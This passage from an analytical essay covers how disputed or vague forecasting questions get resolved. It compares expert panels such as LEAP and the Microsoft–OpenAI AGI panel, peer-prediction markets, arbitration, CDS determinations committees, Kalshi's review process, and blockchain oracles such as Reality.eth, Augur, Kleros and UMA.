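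The Forecasting Research Institute takes a different approach, polling a much larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts, known as LEAP. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It would be very hard to rule on which of them came true, so the institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030. Respondents now predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, in the wording quoted by *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The institute can then use the panel's actual split as the answer and score everyone against it.

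The first version of the paper reported the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After critics objected, the institute corrected this to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. These two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would choose it even if it didn't. Her best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is then 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15%, or 21.5%, more than twice her probability of rapid progress.

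That calculation is right because the institute scores forecasts by their squared error. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 15%. Few people work this out in the middle of a survey, and at least one respondent has said he answered the simpler question about rapid progress itself. It is therefore unclear what the 23% measures.

Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's designers, has defended the wording. He argues that if a stubborn expert will always call progress rapid, asking what the other experts will say separates that expert's attitude from a prediction that researchers can check. This is a fair reason to ask about the panel, but it would have been better to ask for the expert's own probability as well, because it can't be inferred from a forecast of how the panel will split.

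LEAP's results also suggest how much the choice of panel members could matter. A quarter of its experts expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Yet Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry or policy. If rulings vary as forecasts do, choosing one member from each profession won't do much to balance a panel of five. But rulings may vary less, because the judges will have evidence that forecasters lack.

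### "Agreed upon by industry experts"

Victor Li's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market, would resolve yes if weak AGI had been achieved "and is agreed upon by industry experts". Its rules named no experts and included no vote. When traders asked how this would work, Li said he would rule yes if he believed that an AI qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He admitted that the majority was "a vague measure" and said he would use common sense.

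The market therefore had a single judge, Li, who had to guess the opinions of experts whom nobody would poll. He was also betting on no, because he expected weak AGI to arrive but doubted that the experts would recognise it. His reasoning was honest and he explained it openly, but he stood to gain if he judged that the experts had not recognised weak AGI.

One trader objected that asking industry experts about AI was like asking a car salesman how good the car is. LEAP's results give this objection limited support. People working in industry made forecasts similar to other experts', but the leaders of the top AI companies expected far faster progress than the median expert. A judge who took "industry experts" to mean a few famous chief executives could rule differently from one who consulted a broad survey. Li could have avoided this by naming five people, or by naming a survey and the share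 of its respondents who had to agree.

### A panel to verify AGI

Far more money depended on a panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. It would also keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to hosting OpenAI's API until AGI. Its rights to the models and products would run through 2032 in any case.

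On these terms, OpenAI stood to gain if the panel confirmed AGI and Microsoft if it did not, although Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI's business. The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel, who would appoint them, how they would vote or what they would count as AGI. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could have stopped a false claim but could have done nothing if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it.

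Willison (2026) sets out the companies' earlier definitions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement required systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Despite the dollar figure, a panel couldn't have settled this from a set of accounts, because it would have had to judge what the systems could earn, which is another counterfactual question. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged.

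Two months later the panel had lost its role. OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Willison concluded, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported, that the AGI clause was gone. The panel apparently never had to rule.

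The two companies replaced an expert judgment with a date, and OpenAI gave greater predictability as a reason for the new deal. They renegotiated several other terms at the same time, so the change doesn't prove that they distrusted the panel. Still, someone writing a forecasting question might prefer a calendar date or a sum of money, if either will serve the purpose, because using one takes less work than asking experts to define AGI.

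### Paying judges when nobody can check them

Forecasters can be scored once the outcome is known, but judges of a vague question decide the outcome themselves, so no later fact can show who judged well. If the question requires reading a long novel, a flat fee gives them little reason to read it carefully. Paying them for agreeing with each other may be worse. A judge who has found a subtle reason to say yes, but expects the others to miss it, would earn more by saying no. The judges could also all agree to say no and collect their money without reading the novel.

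*Peer prediction* is a family of payment schemes that score each person's report against other people's reports, but try to make honesty the most profitable strategy. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build such a scheme into a market that never needs to learn the true outcome. It works as follows:

1. The organiser announces a starting probability and picks three numbers: the chance *α* that the market ends after each report, the number *k* of final participants who will get a flat fee, and the size of that fee.
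2. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with whatever he or she knows privately, and reports a probability once.
3. After each report, a random draw ends the market with probability *α*, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
4. The last forecast, *r*, takes the place of the outcome. The organiser scores everyone except the final *k* participants on whether they moved the forecast closer to *r*.
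5. The final *k* participants, including the last one, receive the flat fee.

If a participant changes the forecast from *p*₀ to *p*, the score is

*r* × ln(*p* / *p*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*₀))

Someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% scores about +0.17 if the last forecast is 80% and −0.17 if it is 40%. Someone who leaves it at 50% scores zero. With *α* at 4%, the market has 25 participants on average. If *k* is 5, each participant has about an 18% chance of getting the flat fee and an 82% chance of being scored.

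Paying the last few participants a flat fee counters an incentive to exaggerate. Agreeing on a confident forecast pays more than agreeing on an uncertain one, so a participant might overstate a view to push later forecasts towards certainty. The exaggeration has little effect if enough people with their own information forecast afterwards. The organiser therefore scores only participants who have at least *k* others after them.

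The necessary *k* is inconveniently large for a panel of experts. Suppose each participant has one piece of evidence that points to the right answer 80% of the time. Under the paper's formula, it takes 21 later participants to guarantee that anyone's expectation of the last forecast is within one percentage point of what they honestly believe. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the scheme clearly suits a crowd better than a panel of five. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest getting round this by putting *k* trusted people at the end. A question's author could let the public forecast first and have the expert panel finish.

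The proof that participants do best by reporting honestly requires strong assumptions. Participants must be rational, care only about their expected payment, and start from the same probabilities before seeing their private evidence. Each person's evidence must be informative, and independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. There are other equilibria, but the one in which everyone repeats the same forecast gives every scored participant zero. Srinivasan and colleagues say that experiments on related schemes have been limited, with mixed results, and that testing their own design is the most important next step.

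The assumption of independence fails when participants misread the question in the same way. In a hypothetical market of this kind on the translation question, nearly everyone takes "as good as" to mean "as popular with readers". The forecast has reached 70% when a participant who reads Polish notices the reversed sentences and reports 20%. Later participants ignore her, and the last forecast is 95%. She scores −1.14, but would have scored +0.11 if she had agreed with the others and reported 80%. If she had foreseen their reaction, she would have had an incentive to keep quiet about the errors.

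A borderline case may have no true answer for evidence to support. The market can then reward people for predicting which reading later participants will adopt. That may be acceptable if "right" means what most participants would say, but not if the question's author wanted to know whether publishers can trust the translation.

### A panel and the translation question

Suppose the panel consists of two literary translators, a publisher's editor, a machine-translation researcher and a critic who reads only English. All five accept the study's figures. The translators and the editor vote no because of the AI's serious errors, and the other two vote yes because of the readers' preferences. The ruling is no, or 40% if the question resolves to the share of yes votes. Replacing the editor with a second machine-translation researcher could easily change the ruling to yes.

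How a panel votes can matter as much as who is on it. Three judges might all rule no for different reasons. The first insists on a test with a whole novel, the second can't accept the serious errors, and the third thinks the AI should match top translators. Each judge is satisfied on the other two points. If they vote on the final answer, it is no by 3–0. But if they vote on each issue separately, they decide by 2–1 each time that passages are enough, that the errors are acceptable and that the average professional is the right comparison, so the answer becomes yes. The resolution criteria should therefore specify which vote counts before anyone knows how the judges will divide.

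## What formal arbitration does differently

The judges and panels described so far can rule without hearing from anyone. In arbitration, people agree in writing that a private judge will settle a dispute between them. Each side presents its evidence and answers the other's, and the ruling, called an *award*, binds them much as a court judgment would. The arbitrator doesn't have to be an expert on the subject, because both sides have a strong incentive to supply the expertise.

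Lawyers distinguish arbitration from *expert determination*, in which the parties to a contract agree to send a technical question to a specialist, such as an accountant who values a company's unsold stock. The specialist can rely on personal knowledge and usually doesn't have to hold a hearing. A panel of translators and researchers voting on what they know is closer to expert determination than to arbitration. Arbitration also differs from a court case, where the state supplies the judge, the defendant doesn't have to consent, hearings are normally public, and the loser can often appeal on points of law.

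### From agreement to award

An arbitrator can decide only what the parties agreed to arbitrate. *Robinhood Loses Bid to Arbitrate Sports Event Contract Suit* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 a US judge ruled that an arbitration clause used by Robinhood, a brokerage, did not cover claims about sports event contracts. The judge did not decide the claims themselves. A forecasting site that wants arbitrators to settle disputed resolutions should therefore mention resolutions in its arbitration clause rather than rely on general terms of use.

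The parties also choose how to appoint the arbitrators. Many use the rules of UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, which anyone can write into a contract. If the parties want one arbitrator but can't agree on a name, an outside appointing authority can send both sides the same list of at least three people. Each side strikes out the names it objects to and ranks the rest. If they want three arbitrators, each side picks one, and those two choose the third, who presides. On a question about AI and translation, the yes side might pick a machine-learning researcher and the no side a translator, so the third arbitrator could decide the outcome.

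Under the same rules, arbitrators must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality or independence. A party then has 15 days to challenge the appointment, and if the arbitrator won't step down, the appointing authority can decide the challenge. An arbitrator would clearly have to disclose shares in an AI developer. A general belief that AI is overrated probably wouldn't disqualify anyone, but a published opinion on how the disputed question should resolve might.

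Next, the tribunal settles what it has to decide. The 2021 rules of the International Chamber of Commerce required the arbitrators to draw up terms of reference at the start, normally with a list of issues. Such a list would help when three judges all say no for different reasons, because everybody would know which issues were open. The parties would still have to agree whether the tribunal votes on each issue or only on the result.

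Each side then sees the other's evidence and can question its witnesses, which changes what the judge hears. In the self-resolving market described earlier, the participant who read Polish and noticed the reversed sentences lost money by mentioning them. In an arbitration, the no side would pay her to testify, and the yes side would look for mistakes in what she said.

UNCITRAL's rules require written reasons for an award unless the parties agree otherwise, but publishing the award normally needs the parties' consent. A forecasting site should obtain that consent in advance so that forecasters can learn from the rulings and the published reasons can serve as precedents.

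The losing side has few ways out. More than 170 states have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to enforce arbitration awards made in other countries. A court can refuse for only a handful of reasons:

- the agreement to arbitrate was invalid
- a party had no proper notice or no chance to present its case
- the arbitrators decided something outside the agreement
- the tribunal or its procedure departed from what the parties had agreed
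- the award is not yet binding, or a court where the arbitration took place has set it aside
- the law doesn't allow arbitration of the subject, or enforcement would violate public policy

Misreading the contract isn't on the list. Many countries use nearly the same grounds for setting aside an award made on their own territory, though England also allows an appeal on a point of law unless the parties exclude it. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the US Supreme Court let an arbitrator's reading of a contract stand without deciding whether it was correct. Traders who sign an arbitration clause therefore get a fair hearing and an end to the dispute, but very little protection if the arbitrator misreads the question.

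### How arbitrators read unclear words

The details depend on which country's law governs the contract, but most arbitrators start from the ordinary meaning of the words, as a reasonable person in the parties' position would have understood them. They read each phrase in the context of the whole document and consider the agreement's purpose. They may also look at *trade usage*, the meaning a word has among people in that line of business. If the wording is still unclear, they may prefer the reading that is worse for whoever drafted it, a rule called *contra proferentem*.

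In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.* (1960), a court used these tools to decide what "chicken" meant in a contract. A Swiss company had ordered frozen chickens from a New York seller and received older birds, suitable only for stewing. It argued that "chicken" meant a young bird fit for broiling or frying. The judge, Henry Friendly, considered dictionaries, witnesses from the poultry trade, government grading rules and the contract price for the larger birds, which was below the market price for young ones. The evidence supported both readings, and the buyer lost because it had the burden of proving that the contract used the word in the narrower sense.

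The burden of proof is probably the most useful rule that forecasting sites could borrow from arbitration. Context and trade usage help a resolver choose between two readings of an ambiguous phrase. They help less with a vague one, since no dictionary specifies how many mistranslations a good translator makes. A burden of proof gives the resolver an answer when nothing else settles the question, and forecasters know that answer in advance. If the yes side has to prove its case, a forecaster can assume that an evenly balanced dispute will resolve no.

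Interpreting ambiguous words against whoever drafted them works less well when an exchange writes the contract and takes no position in it, because the rule then favors neither side. It would help more on Manifold, where a market's creator may also trade. Victor Li bet on no in his own market about weak AGI, so the rule would have counted any ambiguity in his phrase "industry experts" against him.

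Unlike most contracts, forecasting questions also have thousands of parties who never negotiated with each other. Two companies can fairly ask an arbitrator to consider the emails they exchanged before signing, but a forecaster who joined later can't have known what the question's author said privately. An arbitrator of a forecasting question should therefore consider only what was public, such as the criteria, the background text and the author's comments on the page, and should give less weight to comments that appeared after most people had forecast.

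### The cultured-meat bet

Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris did something similar on a small scale in their bet on cultured meat, but they chose their arbiter only after the dispute had begun. By then each could probably guess how a given candidate would rule, and either could have stalled by rejecting every name. They evidently trusted each other enough to avoid that. Strangers with money at stake may not trust each other that much, which is why arbitration rules let an outsider appoint the arbiter.

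The tools of interpretation would have settled part of the dispute. While the test kitchen was giving its meat away, it wasn't selling it in the ordinary sense. The bet's apparent purpose supports the same reading, because a company can give away a meal that cost it far more than the bet's $100 limit to produce. The tools conflict on timing, because "by the end of 2021" ordinarily covers anything that happened earlier, while "regularly sells" suggests that the restaurant should still have been selling the meat then. If both men had agreed on the wording, the arbitrator could not have read it against either of them as the drafter, and would have had to rely on the burden of proof.

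A ruling can be sound even if the arbitrator has uncomfortable doubts about it. Most civil disputes are decided by what is more likely than not, so an arbitrator can properly rule while thinking there is a 40% chance of being wrong.

### Choosing between two numbers

Arbitrators who can pick any figure may split the difference, which rewards each side for making an extreme demand. In *final-offer arbitration*, each side submits a number and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Major League Baseball settles some salary disputes this way. A player who asks for far too much makes the club's figure look reasonable, so both sides have a reason to moderate their demands.

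A simple model shows how much. Suppose a question can resolve to a percentage, and the arbitrator will choose whichever offer is closer to the figure he or she privately thinks fair. The yes side offers *h*, the no side offers *l*, and neither knows the arbitrator's figure. If the yes side raises its offer by one point, it gains a point whenever it wins. But the midpoint between the offers also rises by half a point, which makes it slightly more likely to lose the whole gap, *h* − *l*. When both sides are equally likely to win, these effects balance at

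*h* − *l* = 1 / *f*(*m*)

where *m* is the midpoint and *f*(*m*) is the probability density of the arbitrator's figure there. For a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the gap is *σ*√(2π), or about 2.5*σ*. If both sides expect a figure around 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, they will offer about 52.5% and 27.5%. With a more predictable arbitrator and a standard deviation of 4 points, the offers will be about 45% and 35%, and the sides may well settle. The model assumes that both sides care only about their average winnings. People who dislike risk will usually make more moderate offers.

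The procedure would suit a question such as how much the Chinese government spent on training AI models, where two analysts could each defend an estimate. It would also make it harder for a biased judge to quietly move a percentage ruling from 40% to 55%, because the judge would have to pick one of the two offers. The drawback is that if the judge picks the wrong one, the loser bears the whole difference between them.

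On a yes-or-no question, the sides can't moderate their offers. The offers are 0% and 100%, and the arbitrator chooses between them as any judge would. Having the sides propose a threshold instead doesn't help once they know the result. In the translation question, the AI made three times as many serious errors as the professional. The yes side would propose allowing three times as many and the no side 2.99 times as many, so the arbitrator would still be deciding the original question.

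### The committees that rule on defaults

The closest financial equivalent to resolving a forecasting question is ruling on whether a borrower has defaulted. A credit default swap (CDS) works much like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a *credit event*, such as bankruptcy, a missed payment or certain kinds of debt restructuring. Many people hold swaps on the same borrower, and they all need the same answer. *A Cornerstone of CDS Clearing* (2024), from the industry's trade association, ISDA, traces the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, which began work in 2009, to this need for a single, standard way to decide.

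Five regional committees now rule on these questions. DC Administration Services (2026) announced the members serving from 29 April 2026. Eleven firms vote on the committees for the Americas and for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Eight are dealers, including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank, and three are investment firms (Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO). Two clearing houses are also members of these committees but don't vote.

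Key decisions need the support of 80% of the voting members, and an external panel decides if neither answer reaches that share, according to *CDS market revamp aims to fix the (de)faults*. When all eleven firms vote, nine must agree, so any three can send a question to the panel by dissenting from the majority. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *External Review Panel List* (2025) has six possible reviewers for the Americas. Those for Europe, the Middle East and Africa include four King's Counsel, who are senior barristers.

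Greece's debt restructuring in 2012 tested how closely a committee would follow the wording of its contracts. Early that year, the Greek government was asking bondholders to swap their bonds for new ones worth far less. On 1 March the committee ruled unanimously that no credit event had occurred yet, and critics questioned the point of insurance that didn't cover this. Eight days later, Greece used a new legal power to force the exchange on holders who had refused, and the committee ruled unanimously that a credit event had occurred. An auction valued the bonds at 21.5% of face value, so sellers of protection had to pay the other 78.5%.

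The committee's members disagreed about Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank created from a failed one. At the end of 2015, Portugal's central bank moved about €2 billion of Novo Banco's bonds back to the failed bank, and the bondholders lost heavily. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* reported that the committee couldn't reach 80% agreement on whether this was a "governmental intervention" of the kind the contracts covered, so the question was due to go to external review. There was nothing in the process to support conspiracy theories, according to the article, and no set of definitions can provide for every change in the law or act of government. But the deadlock is weaker evidence of integrity than the article suggests, because it would also have occurred if every firm had voted for its own profit and their positions had happened to differ.

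Committee members can hold large positions in the contracts they rule on, which would disqualify an arbitrator almost anywhere, and they can't recuse themselves. The defence is that every swap has a buyer and a seller, so a committee of large traders should include people who would gain from either answer, and their votes are public. Rules added in 2016 also require each firm to have written procedures for managing conflicts of interest and to use representatives who are independent of certain parts of its business, such as credit trading and lending.

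Opposing interests protect a committee only if they are fairly evenly balanced on the question at hand, and nothing guarantees that. The 80% threshold helps. Three firms with the same interest can delay a ruling and force an external review, but they can't win a ruling by themselves, whereas six firms could under a simple majority of eleven.

Concern about conflicts of interest, and about firms leaving the committees, led to reforms described in *CDS panel revamp wins support, but questions linger*. Linklaters, a law firm, recommended adding independent members, letting a simple majority refer complex questions to an independent panel, and creating a separate body to oversee the rules. After a consultation, ISDA reported broad support for many of the proposals. A new Governance Committee took over the rules in July 2025. It takes no part in rulings, according to Ashurst's *ISDA Publishes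 Charter for CDDC Governance Committee*.

In June 2026 ISDA and that committee chose S&P Global to administer the process. The industry has used judges with a stake in the outcome for 17 years, but one of the changes still to come is a move towards decisions by people who don't trade in the market, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA And The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee Select S&P Global* (2026).

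The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (March 2026) contains two further changes that forecasting sites might consider. Normally, a question goes ahead only if at least one voting member agrees to hear it. Under the draft rules, questions about certain widely traded borrowers would go ahead automatically, so that members couldn't avoid an awkward ruling by ignoring the question. Committees would also try to publish the main reasons for each decision, with particular attention to new issues, but could skip this when the reason was obvious or when they were following an approach they had already explained. The statements would leave out dissenting views unless the voting members unanimously agreed to include them, which is a pity, because forecasters could use a dissent to judge how close the next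 case might be.

The same draft has a riskier provision that would let 80% of the voting members change the rules for a case while it is open if the change served "the general interest of the market", normally after about a week of public comment. An arbitrator can't rewrite the agreement that gives them their authority. If a forecasting site adopted this power, forecasters would have to guess whether the rules would change as well as how the case would be decided.

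### Kalshi's review committee

Kalshi has a procedure that looks a little like arbitration but lacks its main protections. Its staff normally decide each contract from the sources named in the terms. Under its rulebook (Kalshi, 2025), the exchange can send a doubtful outcome to an Outcome Review Committee before paying anyone. At least two of the committee's three members must be "Public Directors", board members who are supposed to have no material ties to the exchange. Members can't vote on matters they have an interest in. They must review the evidence and decide within 24 hours, and their decision is final.

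Only Kalshi can start this process. The rule on outcome review doesn't give traders a right to present evidence, and it doesn't require the committee to publish reasons. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, found no formal arbitration, independent appeal or outside ombudsman for traders who disagree. The rulebook refers to arbitration awards in another chapter, but it gives the committee the final decision on outcomes.

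If nobody can determine whether a contract's conditions were met, Kalshi may pay both sides according to the last traded price. It did this with its contract on Cardi B's appearance at the 2026 Super Bowl. The rules counted only some dancing as a performance, and viewers couldn't tell whether she was singing. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi paid 26 cents for each yes share and 74 cents for each no share. A trader who had backed yes complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and sought $3,700.

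Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* points out that holders received the same amount per share whatever they had paid. Some reports were therefore wrong to call the payment a refund. Someone who had bought yes at 60 cents would have lost 34 cents a share, and someone who had bought at 10 cents would have gained 16. The rule has some logic, because the last price was roughly the traders' estimate of the chance of a yes ruling. But it lets the exchange avoid interpreting its own contract, and it gives anyone who expects such a settlement a reason to push the price just before trading stops. A trader with 10,000 yes shares would gain $1,400 by moving the last price from 26 to 40 cents.

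Kalshi used the last price again in a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's supreme leader. Many traders expected the contract to resolve yes after he died, but under the published rules it settled at the last price before his death. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi followed the rules and then reimbursed all fees and net losses, although some traders doubted that they had been fully compensated. An arbitrator would probably have enforced the clause without reimbursing anyone. PredictionDesk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print* reports that Kalshi then wrote a general rule on deaths, in force from 17 March 2026, which falls back on the review committee if no traded price is fair.

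The lack of a hearing is hardest to defend when the mistake is simple. In January 2026, Kalshi refunded people who had bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games instead of paying their winnings, even though the team had won 12. Shepstone reports that Kalshi paid in full after coverage of the error drew more than a million views. If traders had had a right to be heard, one of them could have settled the matter in a few minutes by presenting a list of results.

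### A clause for the translation question

If the translation question went to arbitration with no criteria beyond its headline, the answer would probably be no. "A professional literary translator" most naturally means an ordinary competent one, which helps the yes side. But publishers commonly require a translation to be faithful to the original, and literary translators are paid to translate whole books. Trade usage therefore favours the no side, which could point out that the AI made nine serious errors and was never tested on a full novel. If the yes side had the burden of proof, it would have trouble answering both points.

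Forecasters shouldn't have to work all that out for themselves. The question's author could include a clause like this one:

1. Anyone who has forecast on this question may object to the proposed resolution within seven days. One arbitrator will then decide it, and everyone who forecasts accepts that decision as final.
2. The arbitrator is [name], or [substitute] if [name] can't serve. Neither may forecast or trade on the question. Both must disclose any work for an AI developer, a publisher or a translators' association. Forecasters have ten days to challenge the appointment, and [institution] will rule on any challenge.
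3. The site will appoint and pay two advocates, one to argue for yes and one for no. Others may send them evidence.
4. The arbitrator will decide two issues. Would readers choose the AI's translations at least as often as an average professional's? Does the AI make serious errors no more often than that professional? The answer is yes only if the AI passes on both. Excerpts count as evidence, and nobody may correct the AI's output.
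5. Words have the meaning that a careful reader would have given them when the question opened. The question is meant to help publishers decide whether an AI could replace a translator. That purpose may guide a choice between possible readings but can't override clear wording.
6. The advocate for yes must show that each point is more likely than not, using evidence published by 31 January 2028.
7. The arbitrator must answer yes or no, and may not annul the question because it is difficult.
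8. The arbitrator will publish the answer and the reasons, including any serious doubts, within 45 days of the objection.

On the invented evidence, the ruling would be no. Readers chose the AI in 104 of 200 passages. If we start with no opinion about the true share, there is about a 71% chance that readers really prefer the AI, so it passes on the first issue. The AI made 9 of the 12 serious errors. By the same method, there is about a 95% chance that it makes them more often than the professional, so it fails on the second issue. The clause's "more likely than not" standard also gives no advantage to a study for being small.

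A court might not treat this as an arbitration, because the two advocates would represent positions instead of clients. This hardly matters for a site that awards points, since there is no money to recover. A real-money exchange would need legal advice and might prefer to let the largest holders on each side choose the advocates, though that could leave small traders unrepresented.

The clause would make some kinds of manipulation harder. A briber would have to reach a named person whose connections are public and who must explain the result in writing to readers who include the losing advocate. The fifth paragraph limits shifts in interpretation by tying the meaning of the words to the date the question opened, although an arbitrator in 2028 would still have to imagine how people read them then. Naming the arbitrator in advance also gives anyone with a large position plenty of time to befriend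 the arbitrator.

### When it is worth the money

If the arbitrator spends 20 hours on the case at $400 an hour, and two advocates each spend 15 hours at $200 an hour, arbitration costs $14,000. Suppose a hurried decision by the site's staff would be wrong 30% of the time, and arbitration would reduce this to 15%. If a wrong ruling sends *V* dollars to the wrong people, arbitration reduces the average amount misdirected by 0.15 × *V*, which exceeds the cost of arbitration once *V* is above about $93,000. These figures are invented, and "wrong" is hard to define in a borderline case, but the result gives an idea of the scale.

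Delay adds to the cost. Keeping $1 million tied up for 45 days at an interest rate of 5% costs about $6,200. UNCITRAL's expedited rules normally allow six months from the arbitrator's appointment, which would cost $25,000. An exchange could easily afford either amount for a large contract. A Metaculus administrator with fifteen minutes per question couldn't consider arbitration, except perhaps for the few questions that already qualify for a Resolution Council.

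The site pays for arbitration only if somebody objects. If that happens to one question in ten, a $14,000 procedure costs $1,400 per question on average. But losing forecasters might object every time, since objecting is free and could work. UNCITRAL's rules discourage this by making the loser pay the costs in principle, but few forecasters would risk a $14,000 bill over a few hundred dollars. A $200 deposit, returned unless the arbitrator finds the objection baseless, would deter most frivolous objections without shutting out people who have found a real mistake.

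## Staked disputes and token votes

A small deposit can stop people from objecting to a resolution without a good reason. Blockchain-based markets rely on deposits much more heavily. Someone who proposes an answer deposits money, a challenger does the same, and whoever is wrong loses their deposit. If nobody challenges a proposal, it becomes the resolution, so most questions never reach a judge.

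A program on the blockchain holds the traders' money and pays it out automatically. It can't observe events outside the blockchain, so it depends on an *oracle*, a mechanism that reports them. The money someone puts up to back a proposed answer or a challenge is called a *bond*. If a dispute escalates far enough, some oracles settle it by a *token vote*, in which a person's weight depends on how much of a cryptocurrency they have staked, or locked up as security.

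Oracles differ in how they handle repeated disputes. Reality.eth and Augur require a larger stake for each new challenge. Kleros adds more jurors, and UMA, which Polymarket uses, has its token holders vote on the question.

### Doubling the bond

On Reality.eth, whoever posts a question chooses a waiting period and an arbitrator, and can offer a bounty for the answer. The first person to answer posts a bond. Anyone can then give a different answer, or repeat an earlier one, by posting at least twice the previous bond. Each new answer restarts the waiting period, and if the period runs out, the last answer is final. Until then, anyone can pay the arbitrator's fee, which blocks new answers until the arbitrator rules.

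A $100 bond that doubles ten times reaches $102,400. If two sides take turns posting bonds, they will have put up $204,700 in total by then, $136,500 of it from the side that answered last. With a one-day waiting period after each answer, the contest could take eleven days.

Reality.eth's *White paper* gives an example with a bounty of 100. Alice answers A with a bond of 1, Bob answers B with 2, Alice repeats A with 4, and Bob repeats B with 8. Charlie then answers A with 16, Dave answers B with 32, and Charlie ends the contest by repeating A with 64. If A is right, Charlie gains 136, mostly from the bounty, and Alice gains 6, while Bob loses 10 and Dave loses 32. Charlie has to pay Alice 4 of his winnings for repeating her answer, so someone who knows the truth but has little money still earns something when a richer person takes over the bidding.

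These rules give people who have already bid a reason to continue. When Dave posts 32, Charlie will lose his 16 unless somebody responds. Ignoring the bounty and assuming nobody bids again, it pays Charlie to post 64 if he has more than a 55% chance of winning. A newcomer would need an 80% chance to post the same 64, because they would have no earlier bond to recover and would owe Charlie a fee.

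Reality.eth's designers describe the bonds as bets on what the arbitrator would decide, so the bidding doesn't establish what is true. The arbitrator can be a person, a company or another voting system. Because bidding comes first, a slow and expensive arbitrator has to handle only a few questions. The designers warn that the system works badly for questions with many plausible answers. People may leave a clearly wrong answer alone because they can't tell which of the better ones will win.

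### Splitting the currency

Augur has no arbitrator to fall back on. As Peterson, Krug and colleagues describe it in *Augur* (2019), its last resort is to split its own currency, REP. A person named by the market's creator normally reports first, with some REP staked on the answer. Other holders can dispute the report by staking REP on a different outcome, and small holders can pool their money. A dispute succeeds once the new stake reaches

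*B* = 2*A* − 3*S*

where *A* is the total stake on all outcomes so far and *S* is the stake already on the disputers' outcome.

Suppose the first report puts 100 REP on yes. Moving the answer to no takes 2 × 100 − 3 × 0, or 200 REP. Moving it back to yes takes 2 × 300 − 3 × 100, or 300, and moving it to no again takes 600. From then on the bond doubles each time. After every successful dispute, the leading outcome has twice as much staked on it as all the others together. When the market closes, Augur destroys a fifth of the losing stake and shares out the rest, so successful disputers earn 40% on their stake.

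If a single dispute bond reaches 2.5% of all REP, or 275,000 tokens, Augur *forks* into a separate "universe" for each possible outcome (yes, no and invalid). Holders have up to 60 days to move their REP into one universe, and they can't move it back. The universe that receives the most REP determines the answer, and every other unresolved market has to wait. A market closes or forks after at most 20 rounds of dispute. The later rounds are slow, to give honest holders time to raise money, and the last few can take more than a month.

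Under Augur's rules, reporters should mark an ambiguous or subjective market as invalid. Every outcome then pays the same amount, so in a yes/no market each share pays 50 cents. A trader who had bought yes shares at 5 cents would get back ten times their money, and so has the same reason to look for ambiguities as the creator of the hypothetical market on aliens.

### Moving to a larger forum

Kleros works more like a court. Prospective jurors stake its token, PNK, and the system draws jurors at random, with better odds for larger stakes. The first jury often has three members. Jurors who vote for the final winning answer share the fees, and those who vote for another lose part of their stake. The losing side can appeal by paying for a new jury of twice the previous size plus one, so a jury of 3 grows to 7, then 15, 31 and 63.

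As with other panels, a larger jury makes the ruling more predictable. If 60% of potential jurors would say yes and all vote for what they personally believe, the chance of a yes ruling rises from 65% with 3 jurors to about 95% with 63. Appeals make the ruling more expensive because they enlarge the jury. If each juror earned $20, the first jury of 3 would cost $60 and the fifth jury of 63 would cost $1,260.

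UMA's procedure, as Polymarket describes it, has four steps:

1. A proposer picks an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For the next two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal with an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal becomes the resolution, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A first challenge starts a new round, with a new proposal and a new chance to challenge it.
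4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders. People post evidence and argue on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours, and then the holders vote for about 48 hours.

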